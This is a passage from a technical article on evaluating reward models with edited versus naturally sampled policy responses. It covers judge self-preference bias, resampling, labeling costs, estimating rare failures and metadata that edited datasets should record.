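$$\text{bias}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

where P(j, f) is how often judge *j* prefers editor *f*'s version to the original, and *k* is the number of judges.

The order of the answers can hide this bias. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order changed 55.4% of verdicts. Counting those cases as ties removes the effect of order, but also any real preference for related models in those pairs.

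The main limit of a crossed design is that it can't detect a bias all the judges share. If every judge overrates edited text by ten points, the formula gives zero. Only human ratings or an automatic check would show the bias.

### Resampling instead of inserting

For transcripts, a team can often replace an editor's sentence with one the model wrote by resampling, as Macar and colleagues did, until a sample expresses the intended meaning. The share of samples that express that meaning also estimates how often the model would express it at that point. If 4 of 200 samples do, the rate is about 2%. But if the rate is one in 5,000, finding 20 examples takes about 100,000 samples.

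The same method could turn a human correction into a response the policy generated. If an editor corrected a date halfway through an answer, a developer could keep the text before the date and sample continuations from the policy until one has the correct date. This won't work when the policy hasn't learned the date, which is often why the answer needed correcting.

### Which method is worth the cost?

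| Method | Main cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct audit | 1,200 human comparisons for 400 prompts | Which feature of the edits caused the gap |
| RATE | Two rewrites and two scores per response | Accuracy on the policy's own samples |
| Policy likelihood | One pass through the policy per text | Whether ratings differ |
| Crossed design | 6,400 judgments for four editors, four judges and 200 prompts | A bias that all the judges share |
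| Resampling | Often 100 or more continuations per edit | The effect of text the policy almost never writes |

Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Human labels cost far more. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, annotators took about seven minutes to rank two answers. At that speed, labeling every pair in the full audit once would take about 140 hours, including about 47 for the 400 natural pairs. A team that can't afford to label all three groups should start with the natural pairs, because they directly measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs.

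The simplest way to reduce the gap is to add labelled samples from the current policy to the training data and keep a separate set for testing. Importance weighting needs probabilities that human editors can't supply. Fine-tuning on revisions before DPO can help a policy learn from edits, but it doesn't correct ratings collected on edited text.

Edited data is still the better choice when natural failures are too rare to collect. If a model gives a certain kind of dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, finding 50 examples means checking about 500,000 answers. An editor can write 50 examples directly, and a reward model that misses most of them is probably not ready for use. A high score is weaker evidence that the reward model is ready, since natural failures may be harder to catch than edited ones.

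The team can then use the reward model to search for real failures. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 100,000 policy samples, and people confirm 60 as dangerous. They also check a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 and find one more. Scaled up to all 99,000, that is about 99 unflagged failures, so the estimated total is 159, or 0.16%. The estimate is very uncertain because 99 of the 159 are extrapolated from a single case, but counting only the flagged samples would have given 0.06%.

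Edits are also better for testing one feature at a time, such as where in a long answer an error appears, and for teaching a policy something it can't yet produce.

### What a dataset should record

Much of this work is impossible if a dataset contains only the final text. For each edited response, the builders should record:

- **The original response**, with the prompt, the exact model version and the sampling settings. With the originals, another team can rate the unedited text later.
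- **The editor.** For a model, this means its name and version, and for a person, an anonymous code and relevant expertise. If several editors worked on a response, the record should list them in order, including any model that only corrected grammar.
- **The instruction**, including any feedback the editor saw and whether the aim was to improve the response, damage it or change its style.
- **The extent of the change**, such as the share of words changed and the change in length. *DynaCF* (2026) describes simple automatic checks for rewrites, which reject one that is identical to the original, shares too few tokens with it or, for some subjects, fails to preserve its numbers.
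- **The rating**, including who or what gave it and whether they knew which text was edited.

Builders should also keep the responses that editors skipped or left unchanged. Without them, nobody can work out how often the policy's answers needed editing.
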